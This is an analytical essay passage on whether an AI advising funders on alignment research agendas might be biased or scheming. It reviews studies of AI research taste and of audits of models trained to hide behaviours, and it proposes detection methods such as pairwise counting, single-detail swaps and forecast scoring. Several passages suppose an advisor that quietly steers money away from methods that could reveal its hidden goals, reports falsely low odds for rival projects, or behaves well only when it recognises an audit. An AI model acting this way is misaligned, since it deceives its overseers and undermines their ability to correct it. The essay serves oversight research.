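*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the broader idea by training language models from scratch on data that differed only in what it contained about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They were then given 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. A model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Adding artificial documents about AIs behaving well, equal to about 1% of the data, cut this to 9%, while documents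 about AIs behaving badly raised it to 51%.

The good examples also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. The bad examples made no difference there. Further training to make the models helpful and safe reduced the differences without removing them, and the model trained on the bad examples ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary data. The study is therefore stronger evidence that good examples help than that training on text about scheming makes models scheme.

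The paper doesn't establish that reading about AI changes a model's advice on research allocation. One question in the second set has an AI recommend how a laboratory should divide its computing power between capabilities and safety research, but the main results pool that answer with well over a thousand others. The question also doesn't cover the choice between rival alignment agendas. The training documents come closer. In one, a mock news article, an AI decides to intensify interpretability research when it could have cut back to preserve its autonomy. The pooled scores can't show whether a model would pick up a preference for interpretability from many such articles, though it plausibly could.

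### Developers' interests

The allocation question also shows how a developer's interests might influence the advice. Its "misaligned" answer is to move computing power to capabilities research, on the grounds that impressive demonstrations attract funding that could later pay for more safety work. Someone at an AI company could sincerely make that argument, and a model that had learned its developer's outlook might make it too, without any plan to deceive.

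Park's experiment, described above, found that alignment training can change which interests a model puts first in business decisions. Training could similarly affect a model's advice about research. A company benefits if advisors favour work that makes its products more reliable, requires many paid calls to its models, or assumes that it will keep building more capable ones. These incentives are a reason to check for bias, but they aren't evidence that a developer has trained it in. There is an obvious conflict of interest when a funder asks a company's model whether to support research critical of that company.

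### Two studies of AI research ideas

There is good evidence that AI systems share leanings when they choose what to research. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, analysed 219,655 ideas from 155 research areas in 12 fields, including medicine, physics and sociology. They combined five language models with five frameworks, which are set procedures for producing an idea. One framework prompts the model once, while others have it criticise its own drafts or hold tournaments between ideas. Each run began with five related papers and an instruction to produce something novel. All the frameworks except the simplest could search for more papers.

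Tang and Yang converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the average distance between ideas in the same area. The distance was 0.554 for AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. The gap is modest, but it appeared in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. Even ideas from different models were closer together, at 0.570, than human papers were. GPT-5.4, the only closed model from a leading US company in the study, produced a narrower spread of ideas than the four smaller open models.

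The AI ideas were also closer to the five starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of them. Part of that difference may come from the study's design, because the AI began from all five papers, while a human paper can cite one in passing and be about something else. For agenda advice, it matters more that only 10.5% of AI ideas had a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. An advisor like this would mostly suggest new ways to pursue the questions a funder already has.

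In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI proposals with the research people went on to do. They gave agents built on six models the literature from four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They measured how well the proposals matched papers that people in those areas published between January and August 2026. As a baseline, they measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another. The agents reached about 26% of that human level in the sources they cited and 18% in their ideas. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

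Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find a field's directions much more readily than its concrete approaches. This holds when someone gives the agents a direction, but when they chose their own, they kept to a small part of the field. The table shows how many different tasks and methods one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, covered in its proposals for research on automating research. The number of proposals matched the number of human papers.

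| Who chose, and with what information | Tasks | Methods | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| Agents with a free choice | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| Agents shown a map of the field and its crowded areas | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| Agents with an assigned topic | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| Agents with an assigned topic and a view of earlier proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

Assigning topics spread the agents out, but telling them which areas were crowded had little effect. The agents in the last row used more combinations than the human researchers, yet covered only about half of the combinations that people worked on, weighted by how often each appeared. The second row is worrying for a funder because an open question such as "What should we work on?" leaves the choice of topic to the AI.

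Zhong and colleagues tested whether the AI proposals that matched no human paper were good ideas that people had overlooked. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 papers and proposals without knowing which were which. On expected success, unmatched AI proposals scored 26 points out of 100 below unmatched human papers, compared with a gap of 15 points where a proposal and a paper matched. The unusual proposals were therefore weaker on average. Matching human work did not guarantee quality, though, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and received the lowest ratings.

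A third study, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), also finds that AI ideas cluster around particular patterns and are less varied than those in human papers.

### Why a shared lean is not misalignment

These studies show that different models can favour similar research even when their instructions call for novelty, but not that the models do so for ends of their own. Most of Tang and Yang's ideas concern subjects like batteries or supply chains, where it's hard to see what a scheming AI would gain by staying close to the starting papers. Training data, approval-seeking and limited skill are simpler explanations. Neither study sorted ideas by whether the research could expose or change an AI's goals, so neither tested for the pattern that the hidden-goal argument predicts.

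Zhong and colleagues describe two cases in which an AI proposal and a human paper took different approaches to the same problem. Both times the human researchers modified the trained network, while the AI left it unchanged and added machinery around it. In alignment research, an AI that wanted to keep its goals would also prefer to leave the network unchanged. But these two cases were about moving data efficiently and adapting a model to new surroundings, and in each the same AI also produced a proposal that did modify the network. Adding machinery may just be easier to propose. If a similar habit appeared in advice on alignment, a funder would have trouble telling it from self-protection.

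### Where a lean could do the most damage

An AI advisor's preference for some research directions matters more for some kinds of work than for others. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work, and argues that subtle misalignment in the automated systems could do more damage in some of these than in others.

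Empirical research means designing and running experiments after people have chosen a goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, with public tests to measure progress. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues consider this work comparatively safe to automate because success is measured by a test rather than judged by a fallible person. Any preference the agents have for certain approaches could still affect which methods they try, but people had already chosen the problems and the tests.

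Conceptual research includes working out what alignment should mean and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt counts the design of tests as conceptual research, though researchers now usually design tests alongside their experiments. Conceptual research has no reliable signal of progress, and Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, calls "humans think about it" a comparatively underpowered way to evaluate such work. Advice probably has the most room to steer research here. An advisor that persuaded a field to adopt a poor measure of honesty would misdirect every experiment that relied on it, including those run by honest agents.

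Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training. An AI advisor's bias in this work could affect the next model without first influencing a funder's decision. In the most ambitious version that Cotton-Barratt describes, an AI that already cares about being aligned reflects on its own training and helps guide it. This could apply the AI's full abilities to the problem, but developers would need to be confident that its intentions were good enough at the start.

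Cotton-Barratt expects empirical work to be automated largely as a by-product of automating AI research in general, because the two require much the same skills. If AI makes experiments cheap while conceptual work stays slow, a funder comparing costs would have reason to buy more experiments, whatever the advisor recommended. In response, Cotton-Barratt would give higher priority to work that complements the experiments, especially deciding more carefully what they should measure.

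## Whether a biased advisor could be detected

To detect a biased advisor, a funder has to find out which research it favours and then show that the preference is mistaken. The first step is fairly easy with an AI, because anyone with access can ask it thousands of questions. The second requires a standard of good judgement to compare the advice with, and the best attempt so far to build one for alignment research also showed that experts often disagree.

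### Comparing AI judgement with expert judgement

Baig and colleagues published that attempt, TASTE, in August 2026. They began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some of its own. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in total.

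Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion.

Agreement rose from 53% to 68%, but only for preferences that researchers had discussed and held with strong confidence. It was 49% after discussion when less confident preferences were included, and 59% for strongly confident preferences before discussion. Averaging two partners' original scores didn't help, so the conversations themselves apparently did, perhaps by correcting misreadings. The 68% figure is rough because it comes from only 58 comparisons.

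For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that an experienced researcher would pick the preferred proposal in 77% of them. The best of the 19 models they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it in 60%. With so few pairs, that is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the other models' results were not distinguishable from it.

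Some models were also sensitive to the order of the proposals. Reversing the order changed their stated probability that a given proposal was better by an average of up to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. For Fable 5 the average shift was about 4 points, roughly the same as when the question was repeated in the same order. A funder can deal with this by asking in both orders.

Two other habits are harder to correct. The first appeared when both proposals answered the same question. The models put too much weight on how well each one answered it, although they were instructed to judge the research itself. Hiding the question raised five models' scores by an average of 17 points, though the test used only 18 pairs. If a funder words a question with one agenda in mind, the models may therefore recommend that agenda.

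The models also weighed the criteria differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. The models mostly preferred the proposal they rated more important, but those ratings only weakly predicted the researchers' preferences. Their novelty ratings predicted the researchers' preferences much better, but were almost unrelated to the models' own preferences. This is a measured bias in how models judge alignment research, and it can be explained without a hidden goal.

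### What a test of accuracy can miss

The filters that make TASTE a usable test also remove most of the cases in which an advisor could act on a bias without being detected. Suppose an advisor picks the better proposal whenever experts clearly prefer one, and picks the agenda that suits its own goals whenever experts are split. It would score 100% on a test made only of clear cases.

Even within the 92 pairs, an advisor could go against the recorded preference on about 21 and still look like an expert, because an experienced researcher would be expected to do so about as often. Also, in the main version of the test, the model predicts how a particular researcher scored the proposals. It could do this perfectly and still recommend something else when a funder asks for advice.

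Such a lean can do harm even when experts are split between two agendas, because one may be far better and nobody yet knows which. Baig and colleagues classified 129 disagreements from the discussions and found that 23% came mainly from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. An advisor could favour an agenda on either ground and find a respected researcher who agrees.

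### Why skill at experiments is different

AI systems do much better when someone has already chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours on a powerful chip.

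Jaffe and Sherburn measured skill by how much computing time a participant needed to reach a given score. If the best expert needed 20 hours and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

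These results don't conflict with TASTE, because they measure a different part of research judgement. Everyone in TasteVal works on the same problem and tries to improve the same score, so it is clear afterwards whose experiments worked better. A funder choosing between interpretability and scalable oversight has no common score for the two. Jaffe and Sherburn say they do not measure skill at picking problems worth solving. An AI could design excellent experiments on any problem people gave it and still be strongly biased about which problems they should choose.

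Performance also seems to depend on having access to the score. When the score was hidden in four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. Still, advising on a research agenda is closer to the tasks with hidden scores, and even in those, Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the problem.

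TasteVal could mislead a funder who treated research taste as a single skill. An AI that has outperformed experts in the laboratory will seem well qualified to advise on what the laboratory should work on. A scheming AI would also have a strong incentive to earn that reputation.

### Counting an advisor's choices

A funder can look for bias in an AI advisor without knowing which recommendations are correct. It could show the advisor many evenly matched pairs of proposals, with one on interpretability and one on scalable oversight in each pair, and count how often the advisor recommends each agenda. An unbiased advisor should choose each about half the time.

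How many pairs would this take? The following calculation is the author's own. It uses a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and asks for an 80% chance of catching a real lean. If the advisor chooses interpretability with probability p, the number of comparisons needed is approximately:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. For an advisor that chooses interpretability 60% of the time, the top line comes to about 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194. Smaller leans take many more comparisons:

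| Advisor's true preference for one agenda | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

The funder needs 194 different pairs of proposals, because repeating one pair 194 times would mostly measure the advisor's preference between those two.

An AI's bias is easier to detect than a person's in one respect, because an AI can answer all 780 comparisons in an afternoon for a modest price. Few human advisors would answer that many. The researchers in TASTE spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and at ten minutes per comparison, 780 would take 130 hours.

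Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) used the method on a larger scale in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They asked five leading models which they preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairings of 72 donation recipients, repeating each pairing five times. In separate conversations, they asked which recipient a user should give money to. The rankings from the two sets of answers matched closely, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). When the models had to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were still between 0.80 and 0.91.

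The models often refused to answer at first, saying that donations are a personal matter. They refused more often when they liked the recipients less, so even the refusals reflected their preferences. To get reliable replies, Slama and colleagues had to write the start of the models' answers for them or tell the models how to start. They also told the models that the choice was subjective. This may have encouraged the models to follow their own preferences, but the researchers did not instruct them to.

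The same preferences had little effect on other work. The models did not do significantly better on complex tasks when the work would benefit recipients they liked, and results on a reading test were mixed. A funder who checked only the quality of an advisor's other work could therefore miss a bias that was obvious in its advice.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, described 19 recent machine-learning projects to eight models and asked them to choose what each project should do next from pairs of options. In each pair, one option came from the project's own authors and the other from a similar paper. They showed each model all 80 pairs in both orders and counted a preference only if the model chose the same option both times.

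The models consistently preferred the option the authors had not proposed in 15% to 36% of pairs, depending on the model. Random choice would produce that result in 25% of pairs, but it would also produce conflicting answers in half of them, whereas the models gave conflicting answers in at most 29%. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently rejected the authors' choice, which suggests that the models share some preferences.

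Trehan and Chopra don't assume that a project's authors chose correctly. In a pilot with ten people, participants picked the authors' option only 61% of the time. The study can therefore show where a model's preferences differ from the authors', but not which preferences are better.

### The problem of even pairs

The counting test has the same limitation. If an advisor chooses interpretability in 60% of pairs, it may be biased, or the interpretability proposals may have been better. To rule out the second explanation, someone has to confirm that the pairs were evenly matched, and the researchers in TASTE agreed on that kind of judgement 53% of the time.

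A panel could certify the whole set rather than each pair. If its members chose interpretability half the time overall, an advisor that chose it 60% of the time would at least differ from the panel. But the panel's rate is uncertain too, and by the same standards the funder would need about 390 comparisons from people as well as 390 from the AI. This brings back much of the human effort the method was supposed to save. The panel might also be biased, and an advisor trained on human approval could have learned the same bias.

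Sorting the proposals by whether they might expose or change an advisor's goals would be more informative than sorting them by topic. A funder could mark such proposals, in interpretability and elsewhere, and check whether the advisor rated them lower than the rest. If it did so across many topics, enthusiasm for one method would be a poor explanation. An honest advisor might still produce this pattern, for instance if such projects are usually harder to carry out.

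Pairwise questions also miss projects that an advisor never mentions. To test for omissions, a funder would have to ask for suggestions many times and count the topics, as Zhong and colleagues did with AI research proposals. Even then, the funder could more easily confirm that a suggested project is good than that no better one is missing.

### Changing one detail

One way to get two equally good proposals to compare is to show an advisor the same proposal twice with a single detail changed. The two versions are equally good if that detail should not matter.

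Researchers have used this method to audit AI reviewers of scientific papers. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a design in which an AI judges the same manuscript repeatedly, with only the author's name and institution changed. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) applies a similar method to 252 machine-learning papers, varying the author's university, seniority and publication record. In career advice, *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test of salary estimates that changes only the job title, to see whether models favour jobs in AI.

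*Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models in 5,757 trials in which they advised a company while reporting to its chief executive. When the executive's bonus depended on short-term earnings, the models cut long-term investment to raise them. In control trials, where the bonus depended on something the decision couldn't change, the models showed no such effect. This makes it much more likely that the conflict of interest, rather than the mere mention of a bonus, caused the cuts. The models' written explanations often included the bonus in their calculations without describing it as a conflict, so a reader looking for an admission of bias would have missed the bias.

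A funder could adapt this design by giving the advisor two descriptions of a project to develop a method for finding hidden goals. In one, a laboratory will use the method on the advisor's own successors, and in the other, on a competitor's models. If the advisor rated the project lower when its successors were the target, and changing only the laboratory made no difference, its stake in its successors would be a plausible cause of the lower rating.

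The method is worse at detecting a bias towards a whole agenda. Changing the word "interpretability" to "oversight" in a proposal produces nonsense if the experiments stay the same, and changing the experiments makes it a different proposal. Relabelling can work for a project that belongs to both fields, but such projects may not be typical. Changing a project's stated purpose is also a problem, because its intended use is a legitimate reason to fund it or turn it down.

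Writing style can also distort the results. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers overrated papers by other AIs and undervalued critical work by people, partly because of how the papers were worded. If AI wrote most of the proposals for one agenda and people wrote most of those for the other, an advisor's preference for a writing style could be mistaken for a preference for an agenda. Trehan and Chopra reduced this risk by having one model rewrite every option in a standard form.

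An advisor's bias can also show in how it writes about each side. The Center for AI Safety tested models for political bias by giving them matching requests on left-wing and right-wing topics and comparing the tone and substance of the answers. It found that bias appeared there more than in explicit statements. A funder could similarly ask an advisor for the best case for each of two agendas and compare the length, detail and number of caveats. But if the evidence for one agenda is stronger, an honest advisor would also write a better case for it.

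### Scoring advice against results

Keeping a record of an advisor's recommendations and how they turn out is a limited way to detect bias. Research is slow to produce results, and even a funder willing to wait usually learns only what happened to the projects it funded. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same gap in hiring, where an employer finds out how well candidates perform only if it hires them.

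Results also depend partly on luck. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) distinguishes good outcomes from good decisions. A project with a 10% chance of solving an important problem may be worth funding, but an advisor who recommends ten such projects should expect about nine to fail.

Asking for probabilities helps, because a funder can check over many projects whether those given a 50% chance of success succeed about half the time. However, an advisor can keep a perfect record and still misdirect the money. Suppose it thinks its favourite project has a 50% chance of success and a rival has 60%. It gives the funder an honest 50% for its favourite but only 40% for the rival, so the funder backs the favourite.

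After 100 such decisions, about 50 of the funded projects have succeeded, as the advisor forecast. The funder has lost about ten successes but has no reason to suspect it. The advisor lied when it gave the rival projects a 40% chance of success, but nobody ran them, so no results contradict that figure. To distinguish a true rate of 60% from the stated 40%, by the same standards as before, the funder would have to run about 47 of the projects the advisor had advised against.

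Economists and computer scientists know this as a problem of decision markets, in which people forecast the consequences of options before someone chooses one. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) reviews results showing that the usual scoring rules can't guarantee honest forecasts if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. For that guarantee, every option must have some chance of being chosen. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that this means sometimes choosing an option that looks worse, and suggests having experts forecast an observable proxy for the final result. In research, the proxy might be the result of a short pilot on every agenda, although whoever chose the pilots would gain the influence described earlier.

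*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who care which decision their forecasts lead to. A payment might outweigh a human consultant's interest in the decision. If the advisor is an AI, the funder may not know what its interest is, or whether it cares about its score at all.

### Forecasts of experiments that will happen anyway

A funder can avoid part of this problem by asking about experiments that are already scheduled. The advisor's forecasts then don't affect which experiments are run, so the funder can score every forecast against a result. If the advisor is consistently too optimistic about interpretability experiments and too pessimistic about oversight experiments, the funder has found a bias toward interpretability and has evidence that it is mistaken. None of the other checks shows both as directly.

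AI is good enough at such forecasts for the exercise to be worthwhile. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a system that predicts which of two research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. It was right 64.4% of the time on ideas about language processing, well ahead of human experts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes 11,488 pairs of ideas with known winners, used to train models for the same task. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best predictions have closed about half the gap between naively guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the limit set by random variation.

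All three studies rely on a benchmark to decide the outcome. An advisor could forecast every benchmark score correctly and still argue that the scores for its favourite agenda matter more. In TASTE, forecasts might have helped with the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations about the facts, at least those that an experiment could settle soon, but they would not have settled the 21% that came from weighing the criteria differently. A scheming advisor that expected the audit would do best to forecast honestly and favour its agenda when weighing the criteria.

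### Looking inside the model

An AI advisor's internal activity might show why it favours an agenda even if its advice can't. *AuditBench* (2026) tests how well methods for examining this activity work. It consists of 56 language models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. An AI investigator tried to discover each behaviour with different sets of tools.

Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that relied only on questioning the model and studying its answers. Some tools that worked well by themselves were much less useful when the investigator used them. Models that had learned the behaviour from written documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against discovery made audits harder.

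The result favours asking an advisor many varied questions over relying on interpretability tools alone to detect a lean in its agenda advice. AuditBench also gives the investigator an advantage, because every model in it has something to find. A funder who finds nothing can't tell whether the advisor is unbiased or the tools have failed. A funder who uses the tools and finds that the advisor rates oversight research above interpretability research still has to work out whether it has a good reason.

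Any of these checks could also fail if a model recognises the test and behaves differently in ordinary use.

### When people can judge the research themselves

Carlsmith, in an April 2025 essay on automating alignment research, is more optimistic about human judgement. Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary empirical science because experiments can show that an idea is wrong, and mathematics and logic offer further checks. Biologists and physicists still have to interpret their results, but rival interpretations usually lead to different, testable predictions. Much alignment research is similar, including experiments on models' behaviour and internal workings.

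Carlsmith gives two more reasons for optimism. AI systems that only match the best human researchers should be easier to evaluate than superhuman ones. Companies that want to automate medicine or engineering also need reliable ways to evaluate research done by AI, so they will probably pay for methods that alignment researchers can use.

The case for detection is weaker in conceptual research, which no experiment can settle. Carlsmith compares this work to philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where disagreements last a very long time. Conceptual research includes setting overall strategy and prioritizing empirical projects, which is what an agenda advisor does. Carlsmith also notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't clear whose judgement an AI should match. If the AI might be scheming, reviewers would have to catch deliberate sabotage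 as well as honest mistakes.

TASTE suggests that even empirical research is hard to evaluate at the proposal stage. All of its proposals were for empirical work, which Carlsmith expects people to evaluate well, yet researchers working alone agreed on them little more often than chance. This is compatible with Carlsmith's argument, which mainly concerns research that has produced results. Two scientists who disagree about whether an experiment is worth running may later agree about what it showed, but a funder has to decide before there are any results.

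## Why the effects appear late and may last

A funder rarely learns what a rejected project would have found, so bad advice against a project leaves no failure for anyone to notice.

Suppose the foundation spends its ten million dollars on research into situations that tempt models to lie, and rejects a proposal to look for deception in models' internal activity. Three years later, the funded projects have produced many competent papers. If the rejected project would have produced a working lie detector in its second year, the foundation has lost something very valuable, but a review of its grants wouldn't reveal this. The review would compare the funded projects only with one another, or with what their proposals promised.

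Every funder misses good projects, with or without AI. In many fields, someone else later does the work, and the first funder finds out what it missed. This is less likely if other funders get similar advice.

### Why alignment may not correct itself

Physicists eventually gave up the aether, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that science has generally progressed by correcting such errors, because researchers kept testing and revising one another's ideas. Such correction works less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, the worst errors might come to light only after a company has released a powerful model, when it may be too late to correct them.

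Alignment research does get some safe feedback. If a coding assistant rigs a program's tests, its developer can notice and retrain the assistant. OpenAI's safety work grew faster after the July incident, so a visible failure can shift a research agenda within months. A company can also withdraw a model that misbehaves. The argument of Bowkis and colleagues therefore applies mainly to failures that a model hides or that nobody can undo. People who think such failures are unlikely will find this premise much weaker.

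One bad choice could also affect later advisors. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps people estimate the probability that its successor is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the successor, and the successor then helps assess the next one. The plan depends on the first agent not scheming.

Suppose the first agent persuades a funder to drop a method for finding hidden goals. The second agent is then assessed without that method. If the second agent has a hidden goal that the method would have found, it will help decide how to study the third agent, and it will have its own reason to keep the method unfunded.

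Errors can spread this way even if no agent is scheming. For instance, later research may rely on a flawed measure of alignment that an earlier agent invented. But the damage may stop if the second agent turns out to be aligned anyway, because it might recommend the abandoned method itself.

### How an early lead can last

Economists call a process path-dependent when small early events can decide how it ends. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. As more drivers choose one side, others have more reason to choose it too, so a chance majority can draw in everyone else. The winning side may not be the better one, and persuading a few drivers to switch afterwards would achieve little.

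Arthur also models a choice between two technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive in random order and are of two types, each with a natural preference for one technology. Research directions could also improve as more people take them up, since a larger field has more shared tools, data and experienced colleagues.

Suppose a researcher's natural preference adds five points to a field's appeal, and each person already in the field adds one. Once interpretability leads theory by six people, even researchers who prefer theory choose interpretability, and theory gets no more newcomers. From an even start, each field has a 50% chance of reaching that lead first. If an advisor steers the first four newcomers to interpretability, its chance rises to 83%. These odds depend only on the size of the lead, so they are the same whether each field starts with two people or fifty.

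In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) adds that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. A student who wants a job in five years has a reason to choose the field that others seem likely to join.

However, popularity can make a technology less attractive. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as good dam sites run out. Research fields can run out of easy problems too. When returns diminish like this, Arthur finds that early accidents average out.

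A Pólya urn is a simpler model with weaker feedback. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing balls of two colours, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. In the research version, each newcomer joins an agenda with a probability equal to that agenda's current share of researchers.

Start with two researchers on each of two agendas, and suppose an advisor steers the next four to the first agenda, making it six against two. The next newcomer joins the first agenda with probability 6/8, so its expected share after that is:

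(6/8 × 7/9) + (2/8 × 6/9) = 75%

That equals its present share, and the same is true at every later step, so the expected long-run share is also 75%. If each agenda had started with fifty researchers, the same four newcomers would have made it 54 against 50, or about 52%.

| Researchers at the start | Next four newcomers | Expected long-run share of first agenda | Range covering 90% of outcomes | Chance that it ends up larger |
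|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Not steered | 50% | 14–86% | 50% |
| 2 and 2 | All steered to the first | 75% | 48–95% | 94% |
| 50 and 50 | Not steered | 50% | 42–58% | 50% |
| 50 and 50 | All steered to the first | 52% | 44–60% | 65% |

In this model, advice has the most effect on an agenda that only a handful of people have started working on. The effect would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because small fields vary a lot by chance. Even without any steering, one of the two agendas ends up with at least 75% of the researchers in 31% of cases.

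In the heavily simplified urn model, researchers never change agenda or learn which one works, and only an agenda's size attracts newcomers. The strength of that attraction also matters. *A Diagnostic for Lock-in* (Kattuman and Lewis, 2007) varies it in an urn model to examine the common claim that a small early lead puts a firm on course for monopoly.

Some researchers deliberately look for neglected topics, which works against an early lead. If one newcomer in ten always joined the smaller agenda, the lead of six against two would disappear on average, but only once the field had grown from 8 people to about 490. If one in four did so, the lead would disappear once the field reached about 40 people.

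Visible results can help or hurt a neglected agenda. Suppose two researchers work on it and six work on another. A breakthrough by the two might attract many more people, but the six will usually publish more, and a newcomer may take that as a sign that the larger group's agenda is better.

Correcting an imbalance early is much cheaper. If one agenda has six researchers and another has two, a funder can restore the balance by adding four people to the smaller one. If they have grown to sixty and twenty, the funder has to add forty.

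### Selecting among honest researchers

A funder can change what a field believes without changing any researcher's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test the drugs. A group around Harvard looked at whether patients died, which took years to establish, while others looked at whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

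Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure and already believed in it. With generous funding, these researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their measure became the default. In 1989 a randomised trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had caused tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

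Holman and Bruner also simulated a field of 20 researchers choosing between two treatments, which work 50% and 45% of the time. Each researcher tests whichever treatment seems better, shares the results and updates by Bayes' rule. Their methods differ, and some make the worse treatment look better than it is. When a researcher leaves, a newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one. A company then pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods overstate the worse treatment's success rate by more than three percentage points.

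Even small amounts of selective company funding made the field significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger amounts reduced the likelihood further. The funding had no such effect when everyone used the same method. Differences in method also made the field less reliable without any company money.

An AI advisor could have a similar effect by recommending laboratories whose tests a scheming model tends to pass, even if everyone at those laboratories were honest and every statement in the recommendation were true. The advisor would be in a weaker position than the drug companies, though, because it would have to persuade someone else to spend the money.

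Holman and Bruner then added an independent funder, which made things worse if it supported the most productive researchers. Company money had helped some of these researchers become productive, so they benefited twice. The field did much better when the independent funder ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. The foundation could apply the same rule when judging an AI's advice. If it funded a laboratory because the AI recommended it, the papers that followed are weak evidence that the recommendation was right.

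### The case of *Perceptrons*

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about an early kind of neural network developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. They proved that if each unit received input from only a small part of an image, a network with one trainable layer couldn't do certain simple tasks, such as telling whether the number of active points was odd or even.

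Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct, but for networks with more layers they had only a pessimistic judgement. Many people still took their book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless. Papert (1988) later wrote that they had "really demonstrated something much less than this".

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reports that Minsky and Papert wrote *Perceptrons* partly because they thought neural networks were wasting money and research effort. Work on neural networks fell to its lowest level in the 1970s and revived in the 1980s, when researchers developed ways to train networks with several layers. Today's language models are neural networks of this general kind, so the field had neglected an important line of research for well over a decade.

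It is less clear how much of the delay the book caused. Olazaran shows that the decline had begun by the mid-1960s. One leading group gave up neural networks in 1966 when its funding ran out, and another had moved to signal processing. Rosenblatt had already failed to get money for larger machines. The main US military funder of AI preferred symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols according to explicit rules and suited the digital computers of the time. An official who had funded Rosenblatt's early work doubted that more money would have achieved much.

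Olazaran calls the book the "last push", and I think that is about right. Already, before the book came out, nobody knew how to train networks with several layers, and the book probably discouraged people from trying to work it out.

### The case of the Lighthill report

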